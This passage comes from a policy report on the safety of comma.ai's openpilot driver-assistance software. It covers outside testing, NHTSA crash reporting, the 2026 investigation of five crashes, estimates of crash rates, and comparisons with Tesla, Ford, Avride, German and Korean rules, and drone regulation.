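Deliberately misleading images are probably rare on real roads, but rain, glare or an unusual vehicle could also cause the software to misjudge a distance. The studies therefore matter more for what they show about safeguards.

### comma.ai's own warnings

comma.ai has published many of these weaknesses itself. Its *Limitations* page warns that many factors can stop openpilot's speed control from working as intended, including "vehicles in the same lane that are not moving". It also lists the case in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle, and any situation that requires abrupt braking. On curves, openpilot may fail to detect a car in its lane and accelerate to the speed the driver has set.

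| Situation | comma.ai's warning about speed control | What outside testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead stops suddenly | May not stop in time | Crashed in 10 of 20 simulated runs (Chen, Xiao and colleagues), but slowed at once in low-speed road tests (Chen, Tang and colleagues) |
| Another car cuts in | Lists close cut-ins | Sometimes reacted too slowly on the road, and crashed in 1 of 20 simulated runs |
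| Cyclist ahead | Lists bicycles and other narrow vehicles | Missed cyclists on the road and in simulation |
| Vehicle ahead at night | Lists poor visibility, but not darkness | Missed a vehicle on the road |
| Car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle | Lists stationary and slow vehicles | No crashes in 20 simulated runs, but the revealed car was moving at 30 mph |
| Vehicle already stopped in the lane | Lists it | Neither study tested an approach at speed |

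The gap in the last row matters most, because the crashes under investigation involve stopped or slow vehicles. A website warning also does little to help a driver who has used the system for months without trouble.

Like the steering limit, the braking limit follows an international standard, in this case ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control, according to *Safety*. Carmakers' cruise control also brakes gently by design, so the limit isn't a sign of unusual carelessness by a small company. In a factory system, though, separate emergency braking can usually step in and brake much harder.

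### Carmakers' systems

Stopped vehicles are difficult for carmakers too. Radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars, so engineers often filter out stationary objects to keep the car from braking unnecessarily.

According to a summary by US DOT, NHTSA's parent department, the American automobile club AAA tested five carmakers' Level 2 systems in 2020, on highways and on a closed course where it could stage uncommon but realistic situations. AAA reported that the cars hit a simulated disabled vehicle in about two-thirds of the runs, at an average of 25 mph. *Your car's auto pilot isn't as good as you think, says AAA* (Krisher, 2020) reports that AAA recommended that carmakers limit the use of these systems.

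Those cars are now six or seven years old. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) covers newer ones, although it studied ordinary traffic without staging any stopped vehicles. Drivers took five 2024 models from Ford, Honda, Lexus, Mazda and Volkswagen through heavy Los Angeles traffic for 1,708 miles. They recorded a system behaving abnormally or unsafely 533 times, or once every 3.2 miles, and had to intervene in 85 percent of those cases.

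The most common problem was a poor response to vehicles cutting in (199 events), followed by poor lane centering (151). Inadequate braking occurred 43 times, or once every 40 miles. The two hands-off systems had a problem every 7.2 miles, compared with every 2.3 miles for the three that require hands on the wheel.

Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, found similar steering problems when they tested carmakers' lane-keeping systems in Tampa. The systems performed poorly where markings were faint or lanes merged, and limits on steering torque often caused cars to drift out of their lanes on sharp curves.

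Carmakers with thousands of engineers sell systems that fail in many of the same situations as openpilot, so it is hard to attribute openpilot's failures to its developer's small size. But AAA didn't test openpilot, so its figures can't show whether openpilot fails more or less often than the carmakers' systems.

### Rare crashes, other cars and inattentive drivers

A test of a few hundred miles can show how a system normally behaves and reveal its common mistakes, but it can't measure the risk of a fatal crash. If a system drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Showing that a system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one, or about 175,000 repeats of the week AAA's five cars spent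 in Los Angeles.

Testing a dangerous situation directly takes much less time than waiting for it to occur on the road. A tester can drive toward a dummy car 50 times in a day and learn a lot about how the system handles stopped vehicles, though not how often drivers encounter them.

Testers also cannot cover every combination of software and car. Consumer Reports tested openpilot in only one car model, and each new release or fork may behave differently. The owner of a Honda running FrogPilot can learn very little from a good result for comma.ai's version on a Corolla.

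Drivers are even harder to test, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. *TriDrive* (2026) describes a September 2026 comparison of openpilot's driver monitoring with a rival system, in which 14 people drove their own cars, each time with an experimenter in the passenger seat. Such a study can show which warnings people prefer, but few drivers would start reading their messages with a researcher beside them.

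comma.ai's main measure in its own road trials has a different problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the company compared driving models by the share of time and distance for which users kept them engaged. That is a reasonable measure of whether people like a model, but a driver who has stopped paying attention also keeps the system engaged.

### Who could have tested it

openpilot is unusually easy for outsiders to study. Researchers could run its real control software in a simulator, and the 2021 study could trace the cyclist crash to particular conditions in the code. To study carmakers' systems, Wang and colleagues had to rent cars at Tampa's airport and reverse-engineer their network messages. They recorded the data with a comma 3X in dashcam mode, so a small developer's product helped them to inspect the large companies' systems.

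However, comma.ai publishes the trained driving model but not the full training process or most of the data. Chen, Tang and colleagues pointed out that if such a model fails to stop at a red light, nobody can easily tell whether it detected the light, and they admitted that they had no solution to this problem.

A regulator could have done what these researchers did. For the price of a device, a compatible car and some track time, it could also have tested openpilot against stopped vehicles. It is unclear whether any regulator did either. According to Lambert, NHTSA learned of the crashes it is investigating through crash reports, a consumer complaint and contacts with police. The agency may have run tests without publishing them, and it can still test the software.

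## Crash reports and the 2026 federal investigation of comma.ai

NHTSA opened its current investigation of comma.ai in response to crashes, not tests. The agency learned about the crashes partly from reports that companies must file under an order it issued in 2021, so what it knows about a developer depends to some extent on what that developer knows about its users.

### The Standing General Order

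NHTSA issued the Standing General Order on June 29, 2021, under the same power it had used in 2016 to demand information from George Hotz. Unlike the order to Hotz, this one applies to many companies and to every new crash that meets its conditions.

Under the basic conditions in NHTSA (2021), a manufacturer or operator must report a crash on a public road if it receives notice of the crash and either made the vehicle or driving system, or was operating the vehicle at the time. The system must have been engaged at the moment of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, so the order also covers crashes in which the software disengaged, or the driver took over, shortly before impact.

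For Level 2 systems, the crash also has to be fairly serious. NHTSA's 2022 summary of Level 2 reports listed five triggers: a death, a trip to the hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, and the involvement of a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, dropped tow-aways as a trigger for Level 2 systems. It generally gives companies five days to report a serious crash.

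According to NHTSA's web page on the order, companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as a higher-level one in their reports, or the reverse, and the agency is working with them to correct this. The reports also don't include how many miles each system has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

If a Honda with a comma device crashes, both Honda, as the carmaker, and comma.ai, as the maker of the driver-assistance system, may have to report it. This overlap helps NHTSA because a carmaker may hear about a crash that a small developer doesn't.

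### Crashes that nobody reports

The duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of a crash. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will receive notice of most serious crashes. Other companies have to wait for a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

Even a large carmaker can be slow to learn of a fatal crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two examples from Ford. The company learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford already had a program that collected data from its cars to evaluate its driver assistance, but it hadn't designed the program to transmit crash data.

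The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot regulate carmakers, examined the two Ford crashes. It concluded that without federal requirements for recording data from partial automation, critical information remains "inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers.

comma.ai probably hears about more crashes than most companies of its size, since its devices upload driving data by default. But owners can turn uploads off, a violent crash can destroy a device before it has sent anything, and comma.ai bans the forks it considers unsafe from its servers. A fork's maintainer may receive no data at all. NHTSA addresses the Standing General Order to named companies, so a volunteer maintainer would probably have no duty to report until the agency named them.

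As with the early-warning rules, a developer that collects no data can look safer than one that monitors its users closely. NHTSA could require Level 2 systems to record and transmit basic crash data, but a small developer would have to pay for the connection and storage.

### Preliminary evaluation PE26007

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened preliminary evaluation PE26007 on September 21, 2026. A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The agency collects data on the crashes and the product, then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that often comes before a recall.

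The investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices from three generations (the comma three, comma 3X and comma four). It concerns five crashes in which cars hit vehicles that had stopped or were moving slowly in the same lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and four of the five injured 11 others, some seriously. Lambert reported that the agency's early review of the data suggested openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

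NHTSA also named openpilot as a subject of the investigation. In 2016 Hotz had argued that the agency regulated only physical products that were sold, and openpilot is free. By naming the software, the agency indicated that it doesn't accept that argument, at least when the software runs on a device that its publisher sells. The investigation doesn't settle the legal question, and comma.ai could still dispute it if NHTSA tried to order a recall.

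The opening of an investigation is weak evidence of a defect, because NHTSA doesn't need many reports to open one. In November 2026 it opened a preliminary evaluation of a child car seat after five reports of broken chest clips, according to its list of recent investigations. It also opened an engineering analysis that day into Hondas that failed to restart, but that one followed 701 complaints.

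The agency plans to "evaluate system performance and safeguards", according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026). Castillo (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, on a website for Rivian owners, that the agency also wants to know whether the drivers were running forks.

### Device on, system engaged, system at fault

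Press reports about these crashes often blur three claims. The weakest is that the device was on. This doesn't show who was driving, because a comma device can run and record while the driver controls the car by hand. A stronger claim is that the system was engaged, meaning it was steering, controlling the speed or both. The strongest is that the system was at fault, meaning a defect in it helped cause the crash.

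NHTSA has said only that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Carscoops reported that it was on or engaged in all five, which goes further than the wording Lambert and Castillo reported. The agency hasn't found the system at fault in any of the crashes.

Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data. These are the three crashes with the most public detail:

| Crash | Car | What it hit | Software | What remains unclear |
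|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | 2020 Honda Accord | A vehicle ahead, at about 82 mph | Version unclear | Whether openpilot or Honda's cruise control was managing the speed, and what the driver monitoring did |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | A stopped police car with its warning lights on | Apparently FrogPilot, a fork | Whether the fork was engaged, and whether its changes mattered |
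| Utah, July 2026 | 2021 Toyota Corolla | A stopped sedan, at about 56 mph | openpilot, version unclear | Whether it was engaged, and whether it braked at all |

The Missouri crash caused serious injuries. According to police and lawsuit documents that Honda cited, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep, 汽车商业评论 reported. If both speeds are roughly right, the car did not slow down before it hit the other vehicle, so none of openpilot, Honda's own systems or the driver braked enough to make a difference.

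Investigators can't tell from that which system failed. If openpilot was only steering the Accord, as it does on some Hondas, Honda's cruise control should have slowed the car, and the main question about comma.ai's device is why it kept steering while the driver slept.

The driver monitoring may have been disabled, may not have noticed that the driver was asleep, or may have sounded an alarm that didn't wake them. In cars where the device controls the speed, it can slow down if the driver doesn't respond. In cars where it only steers, 汽车商业评论 points out, it may be able to do little more than keep warning the driver or stop steering, which is also dangerous at 80 mph.

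The Louisiana crash happened in Ascension Parish, where police described a crash that seems to match the one in the federal data. According to IT之家, a RAV4 hit an empty, marked Gonzales Police Department car that was stopped in the left lane while officers dealt with an earlier crash, and two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

In its own report to NHTSA, comma.ai said that the device seemed to be running third-party software. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and other evidence may confirm it. Even if the claim is true, the fault could lie in code or a driving model that the fork took from openpilot. Investigators would have to find out which version of FrogPilot was installed and what its maintainer had changed.

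Less is public about the Utah crash, near Mona. On a 2021 Corolla, openpilot can control both steering and speed. Braking as hard as it is allowed to, openpilot would need about 90 meters to stop from 56 mph, well beyond the range at which an older version judged distances accurately in the Shanghai tests. The crash is consistent with that weakness, but it would look much the same if openpilot had been off and the driver had been looking at a phone.

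The second fatal crash is the hardest to identify. The Louisiana crash killed two of the three people who died, so the other must have killed one. Lambert described the Louisiana crash as the fatal one in the public data, which suggests that the second is the crash in report 30351-1807, which NHTSA hasn't released.

### The "hands free" advertising

In the document opening its investigation, NHTSA quotes comma.ai's advertising at length, including the "hands free" slogan, the 15-minute installation and the claim that the software "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". In its fine print, comma.ai says the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at all times.

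The advertising matters because, under NHTSA's 2016 guidance on defects, a Level 2 system has to account for foreseeable inattention. A company that tells customers they can take their hands off the wheel for hours cannot easily argue later that their inattention was unforeseeable.

comma.ai can reply that hands-free driving is different from inattentive driving. Ford and General Motors also sell hands-free systems, and comma.ai's device, like theirs, has a camera that watches the driver, and Consumer Reports rated an earlier version of it highly.

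Ford and General Motors limit hands-free driving to highways they have mapped. According to 快科技, openpilot works on any road and at set speeds of up to 90 mph, but it doesn't recognize traffic lights or stop signs. Its drivers therefore have much more to watch for.

The claim about driving for hours may be true and still cause problems. A driver who sees the system follow traffic smoothly every day learns very little about how it handles a stopped police car, because that situation is rare. 汽车商业评论 argues that the main danger is that users' trust grows faster than their understanding of the system's limits. There is too little evidence from these crashes to show that this happened, though the case of the sleeping driver in Missouri is consistent with it.

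### Events up to December 2026

comma.ai's report on the Louisiana crash seems to be its only public statement about any of the five crashes.

The investigation was still at an early stage in December. NHTSA had opened the ten newest cases on its December 2 list between October 23 and November 19, and none of them concerned comma.ai. An upgrade to an engineering analysis in those weeks would have appeared as a new case. NHTSA's investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, so this one would normally end between January 2027 and March 2028.

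### Is openpilot more dangerous than ordinary driving?

comma.ai's mileage count allows a rough estimate. In late October 2026 the company claimed 414.6 million miles. Two fatal crashes over that distance is a rate of

2 ÷ 4.146 = 0.48 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

With only two crashes, chance could have changed the result a lot. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* crashes when λ are expected is e^(−λ) · λ^*k* / *k*!.

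A 95 percent interval for λ, the expected number of fatal crashes, runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Two or more crashes would have a 2.5 percent chance at the lower limit, as would two or fewer at the upper limit. Dividing both limits by 4.146, the distance driven in hundreds of millions of miles, gives 0.06 to 1.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

US roads have a little over one death, and about one fatal crash, per 100 million miles. That fatal crash rate is inside the interval, so based on this count, openpilot users could have far fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average driver or considerably more.

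The uncertainty about what to count is at least as large. In an older count, openpilot was engaged for 56 percent of the miles. The table applies that share to the newer mileage total and varies the number of crashes.

| Assumption | Fatal crashes | Miles (millions) | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimed miles count | 2 | 414.6 | 0.48 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Only engaged miles count | 2 | 232.2 | 0.86 | 0.10 to 3.11 |
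| The same, without the Louisiana crash | 1 | 232.2 | 0.43 | 0.01 to 2.40 |
| Engaged miles, plus two fatal crashes that nobody connected to comma.ai | 4 | 232.2 | 1.72 | 0.47 to 4.41 |

The last row is hypothetical, but such crashes are possible, because a police officer at the scene of a fatal crash may not recognize a small device on the windshield or may mistake it for a dashcam. The third row is also imperfect. If crashes involving forks are left out, the forks' miles should be too, and nobody seems to know how many of those miles comma.ai's total includes.

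Even an exact rate would be hard to compare with the national one. People probably use openpilot mostly on highways, and interstates have roughly half as many deaths per mile as US roads overall. openpilot also needs a fairly new car, which protects its occupants better than an old one. Both factors should lower openpilot's rate whether or not the software drives well.

Another difference makes openpilot look worse than it should. The national crash rate counts a collision between two moving cars only once, so an average car's chance of being in a fatal crash is higher than that rate. That chance is the fairer comparison for cars with comma devices.

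comma.ai's total also goes back years, while the three crashes with known dates all happened between September 2025 and July 2026. openpilot may have become more dangerous, its use may have grown, or crash reporting may have improved, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

comma.ai could provide a much better answer. It could publish the number of engaged miles by road type and software version, along with every crash it knows of in which an airbag deployed. Such crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they would give a more precise rate. Researchers could then compare the cars with the same models on similar roads without a comma device.

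NHTSA can order a recall without winning this argument, because a system that prevents many ordinary crashes can still have a defect that makes it drive into stopped vehicles.

### How NHTSA handled Tesla, Ford and Avride

The closest precedent is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which the agency opened in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one, and the investigation covered 765,000 cars (Krisher, 2021).

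NHTSA investigated Tesla for more than two years before getting a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and changed their software. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it had analyzed 956 crashes, according to Quartz. It then opened another investigation to find out whether the software change worked, because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

NHTSA has gone further on much less data in a separate investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility. It upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, among 2.4 million cars.

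The numbers in Ford's case are similar to those in comma.ai's. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, after two crashes that had killed three people. Associated Press (2024) reported that both crashes involved Mustang Mach-E cars on freeways at night, and that BlueCruise was in use just before each collision. So NHTSA had already established that Ford's system was in use, but it has yet to make public whether comma.ai's system was in use just before each of the comma.ai crashes.

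The NTSB's final report on the two crashes listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues, along with weak federal oversight and flaws in Ford's system (NTSB, 2026). A brief glance at the road could reset Ford's distraction timer, so a driver who mostly looked elsewhere could avoid a warning.

NTSB's recommendations may not help much with aftermarket devices. One asks NHTSA to set a new equipment requirement for manufacturers of Level 2-capable passenger vehicles. If NHTSA applied the requirement only to new cars, it would not cover a device that an owner adds to a five-year-old Corolla.

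Avride, a startup that develops driving software, went from crash reports to a recall in 2026. Its cars have carried passengers in Dallas since December 2025, some of them through Uber. Avride's system is meant to do the driving itself, so it is more automated than openpilot.

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26003, after 16 crashes, all of which it learned about from reports under the Standing General Order. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid objects in the road. One person was hurt, and nobody died. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 200 cars.

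*NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that NHTSA thought the behavior of Avride's cars might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride later filed recall 26E059, in which the E stands for equipment.

| | Tesla Autopilot | Ford BlueCruise | Avride | comma.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | August 2021 | April 2024 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
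| Cars or devices covered | 765,000 | About 130,000 | About 200 | About 30,000 |
| Crashes cited at the start | 11 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What followed | Recall in December 2023, then an investigation of the remedy | Upgrade to an engineering analysis in January 2025 | Recall 26E059 in 2026 | Still open in December 2026 |

NHTSA cited one crash for every 12 or 13 Avride cars, one for every 6,000 comma devices and one for every 70,000 Teslas. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the crashes were not reported or counted in the same way. Avride runs its own cars and knows when one hits something, and companies have to report much smaller collisions for higher-level systems. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA initially counted only crashes at emergency scenes.

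Avride's case shows that a small company can get through this process. But a recall is much easier when the developer operates the cars, as Avride does. It knows where all 200 are and can stop using them or change their software without asking an owner.

A software update may not solve the problem. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars might pass stopped school buses. It had already updated every affected car by November 17. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and it opened a review of the recall in November 2026.

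### What a comma.ai recall could look like

If NHTSA finds a defect in openpilot, comma.ai would probably fix it with a new software release. It would notify the buyers it knows of, and owners who run the official version could install the update at home.

Owners who run forks would be harder to help. An update to openpilot doesn't change FrogPilot until FrogPilot's maintainer adopts it and the owner installs the new version. Some maintainers would adopt an update within days, but others have stopped working on their projects. If a device has been resold, or comma.ai has banned it from its servers, the company may have no way to reach it.

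Tesla's recall had a milder version of the same problem. It added a more noticeable slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot switched off, but drivers had to turn this function on themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA asked how many had done so. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, doubted that there had been much analysis of whether Tesla's fixes would improve safety.

comma.ai has stronger options than an optional update, but all of them are costly. It could buy back the devices, which would cost about $30 million for 30,000 at the comma four's price. That is probably more than a company with a few dozen employees could easily pay. It could also lock the devices to approved software, which would make a recall much more effective, but some owners would refuse the change.

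As a compromise, comma.ai could lock only the parts that matter most for safety, letting owners choose any driving software while the device itself enforced a minimum standard of driver monitoring. This would help when a driver falls asleep, but much less when the software fails to detect a stopped truck. If the fault is in the driving model, comma.ai has to retrain it and show that the new version brakes earlier.

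### Who would have to fix a fork

No US court or regulator seems to have decided who must provide the remedy when a fork is defective. The answer probably depends on where the fault lies.

| Source of the fault | Who would probably owe the remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code or a driving model copied unchanged from openpilot | comma.ai | It can fix its own version, but it can't make a fork adopt the fix |
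| A change by the fork's maintainer | The maintainer, if free code counts as equipment | The maintainer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |
| A device that lets any software weaken its safeguards | comma.ai, as the seller | NHTSA would have to show that the open design is itself a defect |
| The car's factory cruise control or braking | The carmaker | The carmaker could blame the aftermarket device |

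The first two cases can be hard to tell apart. If a maintainer shortens the following distance, openpilot's original model might detect a stopped car too late for the car to brake in time. The model or the change alone might not have caused a crash. The maintainer could blame comma.ai for the late detection, and comma.ai could reply that the maintainer used its model in a way it hadn't tested.

NHTSA might therefore prefer the third approach, because comma.ai is a known company with customers and revenue. The company has advertised that its devices can run other people's software, and its rules against weakening driver monitoring show that it foresaw the danger. The agency could argue that a safe device would enforce those rules itself.

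comma.ai would have a reasonable defense. People expect computers to run software that the manufacturer didn't write, and no one recalls a laptop because somebody installed a bad program on it. The company also publishes safety tests for forks and bans those that break its rules. But a laptop doesn't steer a car, and a ban leaves the banned software driving.

A ruling against comma.ai could make it responsible for code it never saw, and the obvious way to avoid that would be to lock its devices. If the company wins, there might be nobody able to fix a dangerous fork. NHTSA could still publish a warning and ask the maintainer to withdraw the software, as it asked Autopilot Buddy's seller to stop selling, but people who had already installed the fork could keep driving with it.

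## Comparison cases: type-approval countries, home-built drones and home-built insulin dosing

US vehicle law mostly regulates manufacturers, not owners, so NHTSA would struggle to deal with a defective fork if it couldn't find the maintainer. Some other countries avoid this problem by regulating the car itself, so an owner who adds an unapproved steering device may lose the right to drive the car, whoever wrote the software.

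### Germany: the car loses its permission

A car in Germany needs an operating permission, which it normally gets through the type approval of its model. FIM-Portal's *Nachträglich Fahrerassistenzsysteme ins Auto einbauen* (2020), official guidance for people who want to retrofit driver assistance, explains that some modifications end this permission, including changes that are likely to endanger road users or that make emissions or noise worse.

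To stay legal, the owner needs a device with its own permission and has to follow its installation instructions, which may require an inspection by a testing organization such as TÜV or DEKRA. The owner should also report the change to the registration office and carry the paperwork in the car, because the police can ask for it at a roadside check.

A small developer can apply for type approval in Germany, where the federal motor transport authority (KBA) grants approvals to individuals as well as companies, and for systems and components as well as whole vehicles, according to its *Questions and answers*. But a type approval covers any number of identical products, while openpilot changes every few months and behaves differently in each model of car. The alternative is an individual approval, which covers a single vehicle or part, so every customer would need a new one.

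When a modification does end the permission, it ends automatically, without a decision by any authority, as the German parliament's research service explained in a paper on emissions (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2018). From then on, the owner may drive the car only to have an expert inspect it.

VG München's *Erlöschen der Betriebserlaubnis, Anordnung der Außerbetriebsetzung eines Kfz* (2026), a January decision by Munich's administrative court, shows how strict this can be. Police had stopped a BMW whose owner had fitted a different hood and trunk lid without approval papers. The district office gave him 14 days to take the car off the road, apply for a new permit or report that he had sold it, and threatened a €500 penalty if he did none of these.

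He took the car off the road, had TÜV inspect it, and argued that the matter was settled. The court refused to suspend the order. It held that the old permission had lapsed by law and that a later inspection could not revive it, so he had to apply for a new one. It also held that the office had been required to act and could choose only how to do so.

The same decision limits the rule by requiring authorities to establish that the particular change is likely to endanger people, not merely that it could. They would have to establish this for a driving device too, though that is probably easier for something that turns the steering wheel than for a hood that might come loose.

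A software change alone can end the permission. In *Europaweite Regelung erforderlich* (2022), an interview in the German trade magazine autoservicepraxis, a TÜV expert said that dangerous changes include unapproved increases in engine power, which today's cars can receive as a download.

The rule is a poor fit for plug-in devices. In the Munich case, the district office pointed out that a lapsed permission does not return even if the owner reverses the change. If that holds for driving devices, someone who tries openpilot for a weekend and then unplugs it could be left with a car that has no valid permission, and the next inspector or buyer would have no way of knowing.

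The fines are small. Under Germany's federal schedule, if the change substantially reduces road safety, the fine for driving a car whose permission has lapsed is typically €90 for the driver and €135 for an owner who allowed it. Insurance is a larger but limited worry. The compulsory liability insurer must still pay an injured third party, but it may be able to recover up to €5,000 from a policyholder who increased the risk without telling it. An insurer that covers damage to the owner's own car may refuse to pay at all.

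Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the device. German cars have a technical inspection every two years from the age of three, but an owner can take the small computer off the windshield beforehand. No German authority appears to have publicly warned about openpilot by name, and no German case about it seems to be public.

### South Korea: police cases against owners

South Korea has done more than Germany to enforce its rules against modified driving software. It lets carmakers certify their own cars, as the United States does, so it isn't strictly a type-approval country. But it has a national ban, which the United States lacks, on owners altering software in ways that could make a car less safe.

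The cases concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Under South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States, American-built cars that meet US safety standards don't have to meet Korean ones, so their owners may use FSD. Most Teslas in South Korea come from China and don't qualify. The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reported that 4,292 of 180,684 cars were eligible.

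The American-built and Chinese-built cars have the same computer, and only a software lock keeps FSD off. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* reports that small devices connected to the car's CAN bus can bypass the lock. Ready-made devices cost around €500. *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod* (Loynds, 2026) reports that a Dutch developer has also published free code on GitHub that bypasses the lock using a $20 circuit board.

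This differs from openpilot because the driving software is Tesla's, and the small developer supplies only the tool that unlocks it. The owner faces a similar legal question, though, because the Korean ban covers installing or adding software as well as changing it.

The transport ministry issued a warning on March 31, 2026, after Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported the vulnerability. According to DigitalToday, the ministry said that a car with unauthorized FSD no longer met safety standards, so nobody could legally drive it. It said offenders faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $13,600).

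Tesla was already acting on its own. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported that Tesla had remotely woken some owners' cars in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey, checked them for the devices and disabled FSD. In China, it permanently banned some owners who had paid for the feature. It also told owners that they were fully liable for any accident that happened while they were using a device.

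In late April the ministry asked the police to investigate. By then, Tesla's remote deactivation had sharply reduced unauthorized activation attempts but had not stopped them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. The authorities had recorded 85 attempts by April 28.

On October 27, Seoul police announced that they had referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought their devices abroad and others had built them from open-source code, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). One suspect was an IT worker who had used information from GitHub.

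The reports mention no action against the Dutch developer, and BGR was still linking to the code in November. The developer warns users on the project's page that the program could void their warranty and that Tesla might intervene remotely. Korean police would struggle to reach someone in the Netherlands who had sold nothing in South Korea, and the owners were much easier to find.

Some of the demand for these devices comes from how Tesla sells its cars. An engineering professor told The Investor that an American-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, and that FSD costs another 8 or 9 million. Some owners of Chinese-built cars had already paid for FSD and couldn't use it. *South Korean Group Seeks Order to Halt Tesla FSD Marketing* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that 99 percent of the new Teslas sold in South Korea in 2025 were ineligible for FSD, and that a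 consumer group wanted Tesla to stop marketing it to buyers of those cars.

### Did the rules stop people or make them hide?

The 85 recorded attempts in Korea involved at most about one in 2,000 of the country's ineligible Teslas, but the count includes only attempts that somebody detected. Suspects had exchanged tips on concealing the activation logs, according to Tom's Hardware, and privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars.

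The sharp drop in April is hard to interpret for the same reason. It came after Tesla began switching FSD off and months before the police announced any results, so Tesla probably contributed more to it than the police did. But the ministry warned of prison at about the same time, which may also have deterred people. Some of the drop could also be due to owners getting better at avoiding detection.

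Figures from other countries are even less certain. Loynds gives an estimate of 100,000 users in China but no source. Electrek described a "cottage industry" of unlocking devices, particularly in Europe, where Tesla owners had waited years for approval. This suggests that a market developed despite type approval, and that the long wait for approval helped create it.

openpilot has users in such countries too, as the Korean fork Apilot and dragonpilot's Chinese-speaking users suggest. Carmakers may also find openpilot harder to police than Tesla finds the unlocking devices. Tesla can inspect its own cars remotely and switch off its own software. Honda could perhaps detect unusual messages on some of its newer cars, but it couldn't switch off a computer that belongs to someone else. From the data its devices upload, comma.ai probably has a better idea than any European regulator of how many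 people use openpilot in Germany.

An owner who could go to prison for using a device has a strong reason to remove it after a crash and say nothing. This drawback of rules against owners doesn't appear in the police figures. NHTSA learned of the comma.ai crashes partly from a consumer complaint and from reports by companies that had nothing to gain from hiding the device. If American owners had faced prosecution, the agency might have found fewer of these crashes.

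The Korean rules probably kept most people from using FSD illegally, which is more than NHTSA has achieved with openpilot, but they also led some of the remaining users to hide their use. The net effect on safety is unknown because neither the ministry nor Tesla appears to have published crash figures for the modified cars.

### Drones: duties for pilots and manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encountered hobbyists with self-flying machines several years before NHTSA wrote to George Hotz. Its first test case concerned a pilot, Raphael Pirker, who flew a foam model plane around the University of Virginia in October 2011 to film the campus for a client. The FAA proposed fining him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying.

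Pirker replied that the rule applied to aircraft and that a model plane was not one. An administrative judge agreed with him in March 2014. That November the full NTSB, which investigates crashes and also hears appeals against FAA penalties, reversed the decision. By law, an aircraft is any device used for flight in the air, and the board saw no exception for small ones with nobody on board. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting wrongdoing.

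NHTSA relies on a similarly broad definition when it says that software is motor vehicle equipment. The Pirker decision suggests that an agency can apply an old definition to a new kind of object. It is less useful for deciding whether free code counts as equipment, because nobody doubted that Pirker's plane was a physical object that had flown close to people.

The FAA had less success with hobbyists as a group. In December 2015 it began requiring owners of recreational drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds to register, pay $5 and mark their drones with a number. John Taylor, a hobbyist in Washington, D.C., asked the federal appeals court there to strike down the rule and restrictions on flying near the capital, according to Lawfare.

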